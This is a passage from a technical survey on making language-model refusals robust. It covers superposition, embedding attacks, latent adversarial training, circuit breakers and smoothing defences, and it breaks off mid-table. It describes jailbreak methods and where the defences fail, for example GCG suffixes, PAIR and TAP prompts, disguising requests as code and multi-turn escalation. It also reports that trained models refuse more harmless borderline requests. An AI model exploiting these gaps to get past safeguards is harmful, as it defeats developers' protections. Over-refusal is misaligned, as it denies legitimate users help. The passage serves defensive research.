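An attacker can combine many small overlaps between features into a large change in refusal. In a toy model that packs 401 features into 100 dimensions, suppose one feature controls refusal. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so let each of the other 400 features overlap with the refusal feature by 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each of those 400 by 0.05 gives a total change of length √(400 × 0.05²) = 1, and each change shifts the refusal reading by 0.005. If the signs of the changes are random, the shifts mostly cancel and leave about 0.1. If the attacker chooses the signs so that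 every shift goes the same way, they add up to 2, twice the effect of a change of length 1 to the refusal feature alone.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this account on small networks whose crowding they could control. An attack algorithm found almost the same changes as the theory predicted, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

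The account also helps explain why attacks transfer between models. Correlations in the training data can force separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way. When the data was uncorrelated, 5% of attacks on one network worked on another, compared with 98% when it was strongly correlated.

In image classifiers, how well superposition explains attacks depends on how crowded the features are. For a classifier that represented ten classes in two dimensions, the predicted interference pattern had a 0.89 correlation with the effect of real attacks. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, so something else must explain most of what those attacks did. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. Other explanations are that tiny changes add up across many input dimensions, and that models rely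 on patterns that predict the label well but are easy to disrupt.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) goes further and suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In its toy models, more superposition led to more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in a real network, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise describes evidence that ranges from models with known features to indirect measurements in trained ones.

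Superposition is very likely present in language models. As Stevinson and colleagues point out, Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a vector of 4,096 numbers. But both studies' experiments used toy models and image classifiers, so the idea that interference makes refusals fragile is still a guess, though a reasonable one. If the guess is right, the fragility will be hard to remove, because superposition also lets a model of a given size represent so much.

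### How smoothness helps the search

A fragile direction does little harm if nobody can find it, but mathematical smoothness makes such directions easier to find. A function is smooth in this sense, or differentiable, if it has a definite slope at every point.

The gradient lists the slope of the attacker's score for each entry of the input. For 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, it has 81,920 entries, all of which a computer can calculate in one backward pass through the model. A small move in the gradient's direction raises the score fastest, while a random move of the same size typically achieves only about 1/286 as much. Because the slope changes gradually, a direction that helps at one point usually still helps at nearby points.

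Text can't be changed gradually, because there is nothing between one token and the next. The gradient is only a rough guide to which token to try, because it describes the effect of tiny changes and a new token is a large one. In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues found that their embedding attacks on individual requests succeeded about four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks on text.

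A differentiable function can still have unstable outputs. The function 1,000x is smooth, but it turns a change of 0.01 in its input into a change of 10 in its output. A developer who wants stable outputs has to keep the slopes small. Making the function jagged would only slow the search for unsafe vectors, not remove them.

### Are the attacks too unrealistic to matter?

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) call embedding-space attacks impractical in the real world, because most attackers can only send text. The attacks also add little for people who have the weights, because they can train the model further instead. Che and colleagues found that brief further training recovered more than 30 percentage points of test accuracy after every unlearning method that had left the model useful.

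Embedding attacks can still serve as an audit. Tests with text show only the worst behaviour that the testers happened to find, and the model may be capable of much worse. Che and colleagues compare their approach to designing buildings for loads well above those expected in use. Such an audit is useful only if models that do badly under embedding attacks also do badly under text attacks that the auditors haven't thought of.

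There is fairly good evidence that embedding attacks predict how well models resist text attacks. Beyer and colleagues ran six kinds of text attack on 33 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, making more than seven million attempts in all. Embedding attacks predicted the results well and took about 5 seconds per request, compared with 29 minutes for the text attacks. But sending each harmful request unchanged predicted the models' ranking even better. Across model families, the rank correlation with the text attacks was 0.94 for unchanged requests and at most 0.90 for embedding attacks. Embedding attacks did better with fewer than 50 requests, because robust models may refuse every unchanged request in a small sample and so can't be ranked against each other.

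Che and colleagues found that, for unlearned models, the success of size-limited embedding attacks correlated with the success of text attacks. The correlation was weaker for a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Harmless fine-tuning and removing some weights predicted that attack's success more reliably. In a similar test on nine chat models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, they found no clear correlation, although the sample was small.

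Embedding attacks are useful for quickly comparing models, or versions of one model during training, but they give poor estimates of how often real users will get past a refusal. A successful attack within a small radius shows that the model's output isn't stable there, but there may be no typed prompt that produces that vector. A failed attack proves even less, because the search may have missed a vector that works, and only a certificate could rule that out.

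An audit can also stop working once developers train against it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* trained models directly to score low on its internal measure. The scores fell, but an attack afterwards recovered more of the knowledge than before, so the training had hidden the knowledge from the audit without deleting it.

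## Does training on perturbed hidden states make the neighbourhood safe?

A search that finds unsafe vectors can also help developers repair a model. In adversarial training, they look for an input that makes the model misbehave, train the model to behave well on that input, and repeat. This is slow with text because each search has to try many combinations of tokens. Latent adversarial training changes the model's hidden states instead, which lets the search follow the gradient. Developers hope the model will then behave well throughout a neighbourhood of each training prompt, including on hostile prompts that nobody has written yet.

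### The search and the correction

Suppose we split a model at one layer. The first part, f, turns a prompt x into hidden states, and the second part, g, turns the hidden states into a reply. Each harmful request in the training data comes with a harmless reply y, usually a refusal, and a harmful reply ỹ. The loss L is low when the model considers a reply likely. Training looks for weights θ that solve

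min over θ, max over δ, of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The difference is high when the model prefers the harmful reply. The inner search looks for the change δ, of length at most ε, that raises the difference most. The outer update then adjusts the weights to lower it.

For example, let the loss be minus the natural logarithm of a reply's probability. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful reply 0.01, the refusal's loss minus the harmful reply's loss is 0.11 − 4.61 = −4.50. The search might find a perturbation δ that changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.5, which raises the difference to 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61. The update then trains the model to prefer the refusal even when that δ is applied.

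Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, re-implemented the method to compare it with their own defence. Their version works as follows:

1. Run the model on a harmful request and take its hidden states at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16 and 24.
2. Change these states in sixteen small steps, each of which makes the harmful reply more likely and the refusal less likely. The change must stay within a Euclidean length of 6.0, so the procedure shortens it whenever it goes over.
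3. Take four training steps that make the model refuse despite the change.
4. Continue with new requests, for 500 steps in total.

Training changed only small add-on matrices, called low-rank adapters, and left the original weights alone. The hidden states are perturbed only during training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than before.

A model could satisfy this objective by refusing every request, so training must also preserve ordinary ability. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried two ways to do this in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. One alternates the adversarial steps with ordinary training on harmless conversations. The other, which generally worked better, penalises the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on those conversations.

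### Ancestors in text classification

This kind of training predates chatbots. Virtual adversarial training finds the small change to an input that most alters a model's output, then penalises the difference between the two outputs. It is called "virtual" because it uses the model's own output in place of a true label. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trace their method to similar work on BERT and other encoders. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues used attacks on embeddings to make such models smoother, and Zhu and colleagues used them to make the models' outputs invariant to small changes.

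Those researchers mostly wanted better accuracy on ordinary text. Their penalty promotes output stability by discouraging any change in output near a training example. The safety versions have a narrower aim, which is for the model to still refuse a harmful request after the perturbation.

### What the 2024 studies found

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wanted to protect models against failures that developers hadn't foreseen, not against people who can edit hidden states. They reasoned that unforeseen failures may be easier to trigger by changing hidden states than by changing the input. Their search was untargeted, meaning they looked for any change that made the desired output less likely rather than one that produced a particular bad reply.

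Their results were strong for images and mixed for language. On ImageNet photographs, latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to new attacks by 68% more than training on perturbed inputs did. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage was 1.1%. They also planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that set off a chosen response, in Llama 2 7B, but they didn't test jailbreaks. Latent training removed the trojans better than embedding training did with one dataset and worse with another. In some settings it entrenched a trojan, as did embedding training and random noise.

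Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, while perturbing only the input embeddings. The models' resistance to these perturbations carried over to three kinds of text attack. Training took 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that searches for hostile text. They also noticed that previous tests had used the chat format when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness, which hid the fact that R2D2 often refused harmless requests in that format. Their own models refused far fewer of the 40 harmless requests they tried, which included "Tell me a story".

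Sheshadri and colleagues made the latent search targeted, so that it aims for a specific harmful reply. They combined it with ordinary refusal training and with the embedding method of Xhonneux and colleagues. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Test | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts that another AI rewrites (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
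| Replies that the attacker begins | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The first four rows give the share of attacks that succeeded. The last column includes two kinds of adversarial training, so the table doesn't show how much the latent part contributed.

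The method also helped with backdoors whose trigger the developers didn't know. For one trigger, the replies scored −10.1 on a harmlessness reward model before treatment, −4.3 after ordinary preference training and 2.5 when the researchers added latent training. Latent training was less successful at making unlearning permanent. Repeated training on just two examples still closed 59.9% of the gap between the unlearned and original models, compared with 74.7% when the unlearning was done without latent training.

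### Why would training on vectors stop hostile text?

The simplest explanation for why training on perturbed hidden states would make a model refuse hostile prompts is that those prompts produce hidden states inside the region it trained on, and the training worked throughout that region. The radii that Xhonneux and colleagues used rule this out at the level of embeddings.

The training let each token's embedding move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of average length with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) times that length apart, so a 10% move can reach another token's embedding only if the two tokens have a cosine of at least 0.995. It can bring the vector close enough to round to the other token only if their cosine is at least 0.98. Unless a token in the prompt has a neighbour that close, every point in the training region still rounds to the original prompt. The models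 nevertheless became more resistant to long suffixes and complete rewrites, which lie far outside that region.

Training may still cover attacks deeper in the model. A small change to the embeddings can grow as it passes through the layers, and many different attacks may disturb the same few hidden states that determine whether the model refuses. Casper and colleagues reason similarly, expecting later layers to represent concepts more compactly. They also point out that real inputs can't produce every hidden state. As with embeddings, the training region can therefore contain many states that no text produces while missing some that hostile text does.

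Training on perturbed hidden states can cover at most part of a suffix's effect. In a model that reads from left to right, text added after a request can't alter the request's hidden states. It acts by adding new positions and changing the states of later tokens, such as the markers that end the user's turn. A ball around the states of the original request doesn't include the new positions. It can cover the effect on the end markers if the training perturbs those too and the radius is large enough.

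Fu and Wang (2026) gave the first theoretical account of why training on perturbed embeddings helps against text attacks, in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They studied a simplified transformer with linear attention, which has to predict a number from examples in its prompt while an attacker alters the last few examples. They proved an upper bound on its error under attack that falls as the radius of the training perturbations grows. The bound does not directly cover refusals, and their model lacks most of what makes a real transformer hard to analyse.

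The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which should be neither very large nor very small. For example, if the matrix doubles distances in one direction and halves them in another, a ball of radius 1 among the embeddings covers input changes of only 0.5 in the first direction but up to 2 in the second, so an attacker would choose the first. Fu and Wang added a penalty that makes the singular values more equal, which improved the balance between safety and usefulness in tests on six language models and six attacks.

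*MixAT* (2025) trains on text attacks as well as perturbed embeddings, so it doesn't rely on transfer alone. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this improves on embedding training at a similar running time. The same paper describes a 2025 result that training on suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length. This is some evidence that models learn to resist stronger attacks than those they trained on, at least when the stronger attack is a longer version of the same one.

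### A narrow set of failures

Attacks of a different kind are harder to defend against. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier latent training showed models too few ways of misbehaving. A search for perturbations that aims for one fixed harmful reply, or that only weakens refusal, mostly produces plain compliance, while real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code and answers in other languages.

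Their own method adds 64 different directions to the hidden states at layer 10 and measures the average displacement each causes at layer 20, without using a target reply. It then adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the table of displacements. This norm is larger when the displacements are large and different from each other. For two displacements of length 1, it is 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all these directions and to answer harmless ones as it did before.

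The comparison covered seven attacks on three models. The attack scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and measure how much harmful help the replies gave. The last column gives the share of requests refused on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Optimised suffixes (GCG) | Requests disguised as code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
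| Llama 3 8B, original | 29.8 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Targeted latent training | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Target-free latent training | 2.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 49.9 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Targeted latent training | 6.9 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Target-free latent training | 1.3 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.3 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| Targeted latent training | 9.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
| Target-free latent training | 3.2 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

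Targeted training nearly eliminated the suffix attack but hardly affected the code attack, as one would expect if it protects only some directions. A further experiment on Qwen supports this explanation. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions out of 512 worked as well as training on all 512, while a model trained on a single targeted direction remained much more vulnerable.

The lower refusal rates are harder to interpret, because Chen, Wang and colleagues included 1,000 other borderline requests from OR-Bench in their training data. That alone should reduce refusals on the same benchmark. They also acknowledge that adding directions to a hidden state explores only states close to the original, whereas the states that jailbreaks produce probably form a more complicated, curved shape.

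### The same radius in four models

Assogba and colleagues tested latent training against twelve jailbreaks and compared it with two other defences that act on hidden states.

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, move the model's hidden states. Training penalises any positive cosine similarity between the old and new states on harmful content, so the new states end up at right angles to the old ones and the harmful reply breaks down. A second loss term keeps the states for harmless content where they were. Latent adversarial training instead teaches the model to refuse even when its hidden states are perturbed.

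Assogba and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require retraining the model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. They compare the features of a harmful request on its own with those of the same request inside a jailbreak, and select the features that shift consistently. While the model runs, they push these features back. An operator can adjust the strength of the push at any time, which isn't possible with the two trained defences.

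Each cell below gives the safety score, then the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions. The last column uses a setting that limits the loss on each measure of usefulness to about 10 points.

| Model | No defence | Latent training | Circuit breakers | Sparse features, mild setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 65.7 | 91.3 / 44.6 | 83.2 / 46.3 | 63.3 / 56.4 |
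| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 81.1 | 99.3 / 25.7 | 87.4 / 35.0 | 70.5 / 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.5 | 99.8 / 17.4 | 74.3 / 85.3 | 74.1 / 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 / 80.2 | 79.5 / 76.5 | 86.2 / 77.0 | 70.4 / 72.8 |

Latent training made Llama almost perfectly safe against these attacks but nearly useless at following instructions. In Qwen it did little harm but gave the smallest gain in safety. The fixed radius of 6.0 probably explains part of this contrast, because the same distance can be large in one model and small in another. Chen, Wang and colleagues chose a push of 15 for Qwen2.5 7B but only 1.5 for Llama 3 8B. Sheshadri and colleagues, who searched for a suitable radius, found much milder side effects on Llama 3 8B. Casper and colleagues had already warned that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret, and they knew of no principled way to choose it.

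Circuit breakers do worse in the study's overall ranking than in this table. The ranking includes a fluency score, which fell below 4 out of 100 for three of the four models. But the judge rated fluency on replies to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are meant to garble. The loss of instruction-following in the two Gemma models is a more serious problem.

The sparse-feature defence can also reach a safety score of about 99 in every model, but at that setting fluency falls to 20 or lower and the IFEval score to around 30 or lower. So the defence gives finer control over the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

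### Wider region or shifted boundary?

In a simplified example, a model might decide whether to refuse a request by its position on a line. A dangerous request lies at 0, a clearly harmless one at 10, and the model refuses everything below 2. Latent training with perturbations of up to 6 units moves the boundary to 6. The dangerous request can now move three times as far before the model answers it, but the clearly harmless request is only 4 units from the boundary instead of 8. The model also now refuses a harmless question at 5, which it used to answer.

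On a line, widening the safe region around one request moves the boundary towards the other. Training can also change the model's earlier layers so that the harmless question moves from 5 to 8, which separates the two kinds of request without adding refusals. Developers can encourage this by also training for stable answers around harmless requests. With a radius of 6 on both sides, the two regions overlap between 4 and 6, and no boundary can keep answers stable throughout both until training has moved the requests at least 12 apart.

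Training can also satisfy the objective just by making the hidden states longer. If it doubles the length of every hidden state, a change of length 6 has about half its former effect after the next normalisation layer. But hostile text then causes changes twice as large, so the model is no safer against it.

The refusal rates on OR-Bench suggest that targeted training mostly shifts the boundary between requests the model refuses and those it answers. Llama's refusal rate on harmless borderline requests rose from 10.0% to 38.4%, and three other recent variants of latent training raised it to between 27% and 32%. Target-free training led to fewer successful attacks and a smaller increase in refusals, to 19.5%, so a larger safe region doesn't require a fixed amount of over-refusal.

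Sheshadri and colleagues found almost no over-refusal in the same base model, with 99.8% of harmless requests answered. Their test requests imitated the style of harmful ones but were easy to recognise as harmless, while OR-Bench collects cases close to the boundary. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users would be refused. If 2% of ordinary users' requests were as borderline as those in OR-Bench, a rise in the refusal rate for those requests from 10.0% to 38.4% would mean about six extra refusals per thousand requests overall. Most of these would affect people with a legitimate reason to ask about dangerous subjects, such as nurses and security researchers.

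The shape of the region matters as well as its size. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares how hidden states differ between harmful and harmless instructions in three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original, one with embedding training and one with untargeted latent training. Two directions accounted for about 75% of the variation in these differences after latent training, compared with about 54% in the original and 49% after embedding training.

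After each model's own main refusal direction was removed from its hidden states, the original model still refused 20.4% of harmful requests, the embedding version 38.1% and the latent version 16.9%. The gap between the latent version and the original could be due to chance, but the embedding version was clearly the most robust. Removing the latent version's direction was the most damaging to all three models.

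Removing a direction completely can change the hidden state far more than the perturbations allowed in training, so this result doesn't show that the training failed within its radius. It does suggest that latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions instead of spreading it out. The region where the model refuses may therefore extend far in most directions but end abruptly in one or two. The study covers only one 2023 model and the untargeted method, and newer versions may behave differently.

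### Stronger attacks and longer conversations

A defence can look better than it is when the tests resemble the training. In the comparison by Chen, Wang and colleagues, GCG suffixes scored 6.9 on Qwen and 9.7 on Mistral after targeted latent training, while TAP, in which another AI keeps refining the prompt, scored 17.7 and 19.3. Target-free training reduced TAP's scores to 11.6 and 11.2, but TAP was then the most successful of the seven attacks on both models.

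Attacks that adapt to a model are much more dangerous than fixed jailbreaks. Without any added defence, the four models tested by Assogba and colleagues had safety scores of 53 to 68 against the twelve fixed jailbreaks, but only 17 to 22 against PAIR. High scores for latent training against the fixed set are therefore weak evidence that it would withstand an adaptive attack. Simple attacks can also work. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their trained Llama 3 resisted nearly all the optimised suffixes but could still answer a dangerous question when the user presented it as curiosity about a history lesson.

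There is little direct evidence on conversations in which a user works towards a harmful request over several turns. None of the six attacks Sheshadri and colleagues used does this. PAIR and TAP try many prompts, but each attempt starts a new conversation. Assogba and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues whose title gives its conclusion: *LLM defenses are not robust to multi-turn human jailbreaks yet*.

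Training that perturbs only the hidden states of single requests may not cover the states that arise in conversations, because every earlier turn can influence the hidden states of the latest message through attention. A question asked after ten harmless turns about chemistry may produce states far from those it would produce alone. Developers could measure how far real conversations move the hidden states and compare that distance with the perturbation radius used in training. If the distance were larger, good results on single prompts would be weak evidence of safety in conversations.

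The models in these experiments have at most 9 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or 2024. The compute required is becoming less of an obstacle to testing larger models. For example, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a less compute-intensive alternative to training all of a model's weights.

### Why it gives no certificate

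Latent adversarial training doesn't prove that a model is safe anywhere in the region it trained on. The inner maximum in the formula is the worst change of length ε or less, but sixteen gradient steps may not find it. If the search stops finding harmful changes, the model may have become safe, or the search may have become less effective against it. A certificate needs an upper bound on the worst harm a change can do, but the search gives only a lower bound.

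The training also covers a finite list of requests. Even if it made the neighbourhood of every one safe, it wouldn't guarantee how the model behaves in the neighbourhood of a new request.

Casadio and colleagues gave small chatbot filters similar training, but an exact verifier could still prove the intended answer for fewer than half of the regions around questions about the chatbot's identity. A language model is much larger, and the known bounds on its layers are too loose to show whether the neighbourhood is safe.

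## Do defences that average over nearby inputs work?

Unlike latent adversarial training, some defences leave the model's weights unchanged. They run the model on several altered copies of each prompt and combine the answers. This approach comes from randomized smoothing, and it should work if the model complies with a hostile prompt but refuses most prompts close to it.

### What a vote does to the failure rate

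Suppose a defence makes ten altered copies of a hostile prompt, and each copy independently has a chance p of getting a harmful answer. The user receives a harmful answer only if more than half of the copies produce one, which means at least six. The chance of this is

Σ C(10, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j from 6 to 10,

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of ten.

| Chance that one copy fails | Chance that the vote fails |
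|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 16.6% |
| 60% | 63.3% |
| 80% | 96.7% |

If each altered copy has a 20% chance of producing a harmful answer, a majority vote over ten copies makes a harmful answer about 30 times less likely than with one copy. If the chance is 80%, one copy is safer than the vote. The break-even point is about 58% because a five–five tie counts as safe; with an odd number of copies it is exactly 50%. Adding copies makes low failure rates lower and high ones higher. With 100 copies, a 40% failure rate falls to about 2%, but a 60% rate rises to about 97%.

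The vote's effect depends on how often each prompt fails across its copies, not on the average over many prompts. An average failure rate of 20% could mean that every prompt fails on 20% of its copies, in which case the vote prevents nearly all failures. It could also mean that one prompt in five fails on every copy and the rest never fail, in which case the vote changes nothing.

### Random character changes

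*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to jailbreaks. The defence makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge, which can be a list of phrases or another model, labels each answer as harmful or not. The defence then returns one of the answers with the majority label.

SmoothLLM is designed to defend against optimised suffixes, the near-gibberish strings that the GCG attack adds to a request. Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies of each request, with characters randomly swapped in each copy, the rate fell below 1% for both models.

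SmoothLLM assumes that changing a few characters in a prompt disrupts an attack more than it disrupts an honest request. A language model can usually understand a question with a few typos, but a suffix found by searching for an exact sequence of characters may stop working when some of them change. Robey and colleagues formalise the assumption about suffixes by calling one "k-unstable" if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change. They then calculate the probability that the defence succeeds from k, the number of copies and the share of characters changed.

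This guarantee is weaker than the one from randomized smoothing, which covers every input within a radius, however an attacker found it. The SmoothLLM guarantee covers only attacks that are k-unstable, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that real ones rarely are. When they changed k characters of GCG suffixes for Llama 2, the success rate fell gradually. Their fitted curve is

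success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

It gives an attack success rate of about 4.4% for six changed characters and never drops below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that the attack succeeds on at most a small share, such as 5%, of the copies with k or more changed characters.

In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy. At least six of the changes land in the suffix in about 98% of copies. Each copy is then safe with a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, which is well above what the vote requires. But the 0.95 comes from a 5% attack success rate, measured for one known attack on one 2023 model. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that disrupting PAIR's readable prompts would take more changed characters.

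In the original tests, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

### Paraphrases

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the prompt instead of adding typos to it. The model corrects the prompt's spelling, puts its verbs in the past tense, swaps in synonyms, translates it, summarises it, paraphrases it or reformats it. A small network learns which rewrite suits each prompt, and the defence takes a vote over the answers. This assumes the rewrites preserve an honest user's request but remove whatever makes an attack work.

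The table gives results for Vicuna. The attacks in the GCG column and the first PAIR column reused prompts written against the undefended model. In the second PAIR column, the attack could test its prompts on the defended model.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | PAIR against the defended model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 76% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swapped characters | 0% | 46% | 48% | 18.7% |
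| Past tense only | 22% | 50% | 62% | 42.0% |
| Summaries only | 4% | 28% | 38% | 29.1% |
| Learned choice of rewrite | 2% | 20% | 34% | 44.2% |

SmoothLLM's last score shows that small changes to a prompt can disrupt harmless requests as well as attacks. The test behind that score checks whether responses meet exact requirements, such as using only lower case, and one damaged word in the prompt can obscure a requirement.

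Summarising a prompt stops far more attacks than changing its tense, probably because a summary preserves less of the prompt. Ji and colleagues explain that a summary can drop the fictional story that got the model to comply. The learned network tends to choose summaries and reformatting for hostile prompts, and spelling and tense changes for honest ones. Some of its success therefore comes from recognising attacks, which it learned to do partly from other GCG and PAIR prompts.

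Text that looks like gibberish can carry meaning for a model. When Vicuna paraphrased GCG prompts, it often turned the suffix into a readable instruction about tone or format. People shown two of these paraphrases and a response to one of the original prompts picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So attacks that depend on exact characters are less distinct from attacks that depend on meaning than SmoothLLM assumes.

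### Noise in the embeddings

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) introduced RESTA, which adds the noise to embedding vectors instead of text. The method relies on an honest request keeping its meaning under more noise than an attack can tolerate and still work. In terms of the plateaus described earlier, the honest request would need a wider plateau than the attack.

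The defence works as follows:

1. It makes ten copies of the prompt's token embeddings and adds separate noise to each, leaving the developer's own instructions untouched.
2. Each copy proposes the next token of the reply. The most common proposal wins, and every copy continues from it.
3. After 20 tokens, the defence drops the noisy copies. The model finishes the reply from the original prompt and those 20 tokens.

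The last step relies on the observation that a reply beginning with a refusal usually continues as one. Voting on tokens also removes the need for a judge.

Hase and colleagues compared four kinds of noise with standard deviation σ. Ordinary noise, which is independent in every entry of the embedding, cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from near its undefended level of 94% to zero as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.04. Noise at right angles to the embedding did the same. "Hard directional" noise, which only lengthens or shortens the embedding, needed a σ of 0.2 to 1.2 for the same drop. A softer version, which scales the noise in each entry by that entry's size, needed 0.5 to 2.5.

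Most of the gap between these ranges comes from a difference in units. Vicuna-13B's embeddings have 5,120 entries, so ordinary noise has a typical length of σ × √5,120, or about 0.7 to 2.9 over its range of σ. Hard directional noise uses only one random number, so its typical length is about σ. It also leaves the cosine with the original embedding at 1, unless the noise is strong enough to reverse the vector.

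| Attack on Vicuna | Defence | Attack success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 94% | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| GCG | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 0.8 | 9% | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| GCG | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 50.3 | 27.5 |
| PAIR | None | 84.1% | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 65.8% | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| PAIR | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 0.4 | 50% | 60.5 | 44.4 |
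| PAIR | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 1.0 | 30.4% | 50.3 | 27.5 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to reference replies, and IFEval is the instruction-following test mentioned earlier. RESTA preserves much more of the model's general quality than SmoothLLM does. But the noise that stops nearly all GCG attacks also removes about 40% of the IFEval score and still lets through almost a third of the PAIR prompts. Hase and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the noise to each attack, which an operator can't do without knowing which attack to expect.

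RESTA has no certificate, and ten copies are too few to give a useful one. Even if all ten agree, the lower bound on the winning answer's probability is only 50.1% at 99.9% confidence, which gives a certified radius of almost zero.

### Voting on free-form answers

A developer who wants a certificate for free-form replies has to decide which replies count as the same vote. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second model to sort the replies into classes. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", a robot's possible commands, or groups of answers with the same meaning. The usual randomized smoothing theorem then applies.

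The defence was tested on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, with Google's Gemma 2 9B sorting the replies as harmful or harmless. Attackers can make such a model comply with a harmful request by altering the accompanying image, so the defence adds noise to the image and leaves the text alone. If most noisy copies get a harmless reply, the certificate guarantees that most still will after any change to the image within the certified radius. The wording of the replies can still vary, and the certificate does not cover a reworded request. For one of the four requests with plotted results, most noisy copies got harmful replies, so there was no harmless majority to certify.

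The sorter also makes mistakes. If q is the share of replies it labels harmless and it errs at a rate ε, the true share is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

For q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.94. Seferis and colleagues conclude that an imperfect sorter can only make the certificate too cautious. This holds only if the sorter is equally likely to err in both directions. Suppose 40% of the replies are harmless, and the sorter recognises all of those but also passes 20% of the harmful ones. It then labels 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52% as harmless, and with enough samples the method certifies that most replies are harmless when most are harmful. Harmful replies that look innocent could easily cause this one-sided error.

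### When the neighbours share the attack

Suppose someone tries to persuade a file assistant to delete a colleague's file by claiming that the colleague asked for it. Adding a few typos or faithfully paraphrasing the request leaves that claim intact. If the assistant falls for the original, it will probably fall for most of the altered copies too, and the vote will produce the same mistake. Both properties help the attacker here, because paraphrase closeness keeps the reworded versions near the original and output stability gives them the same answer.

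*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested this on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 fluent jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks came from public sources, and none were adapted to the defences.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing |
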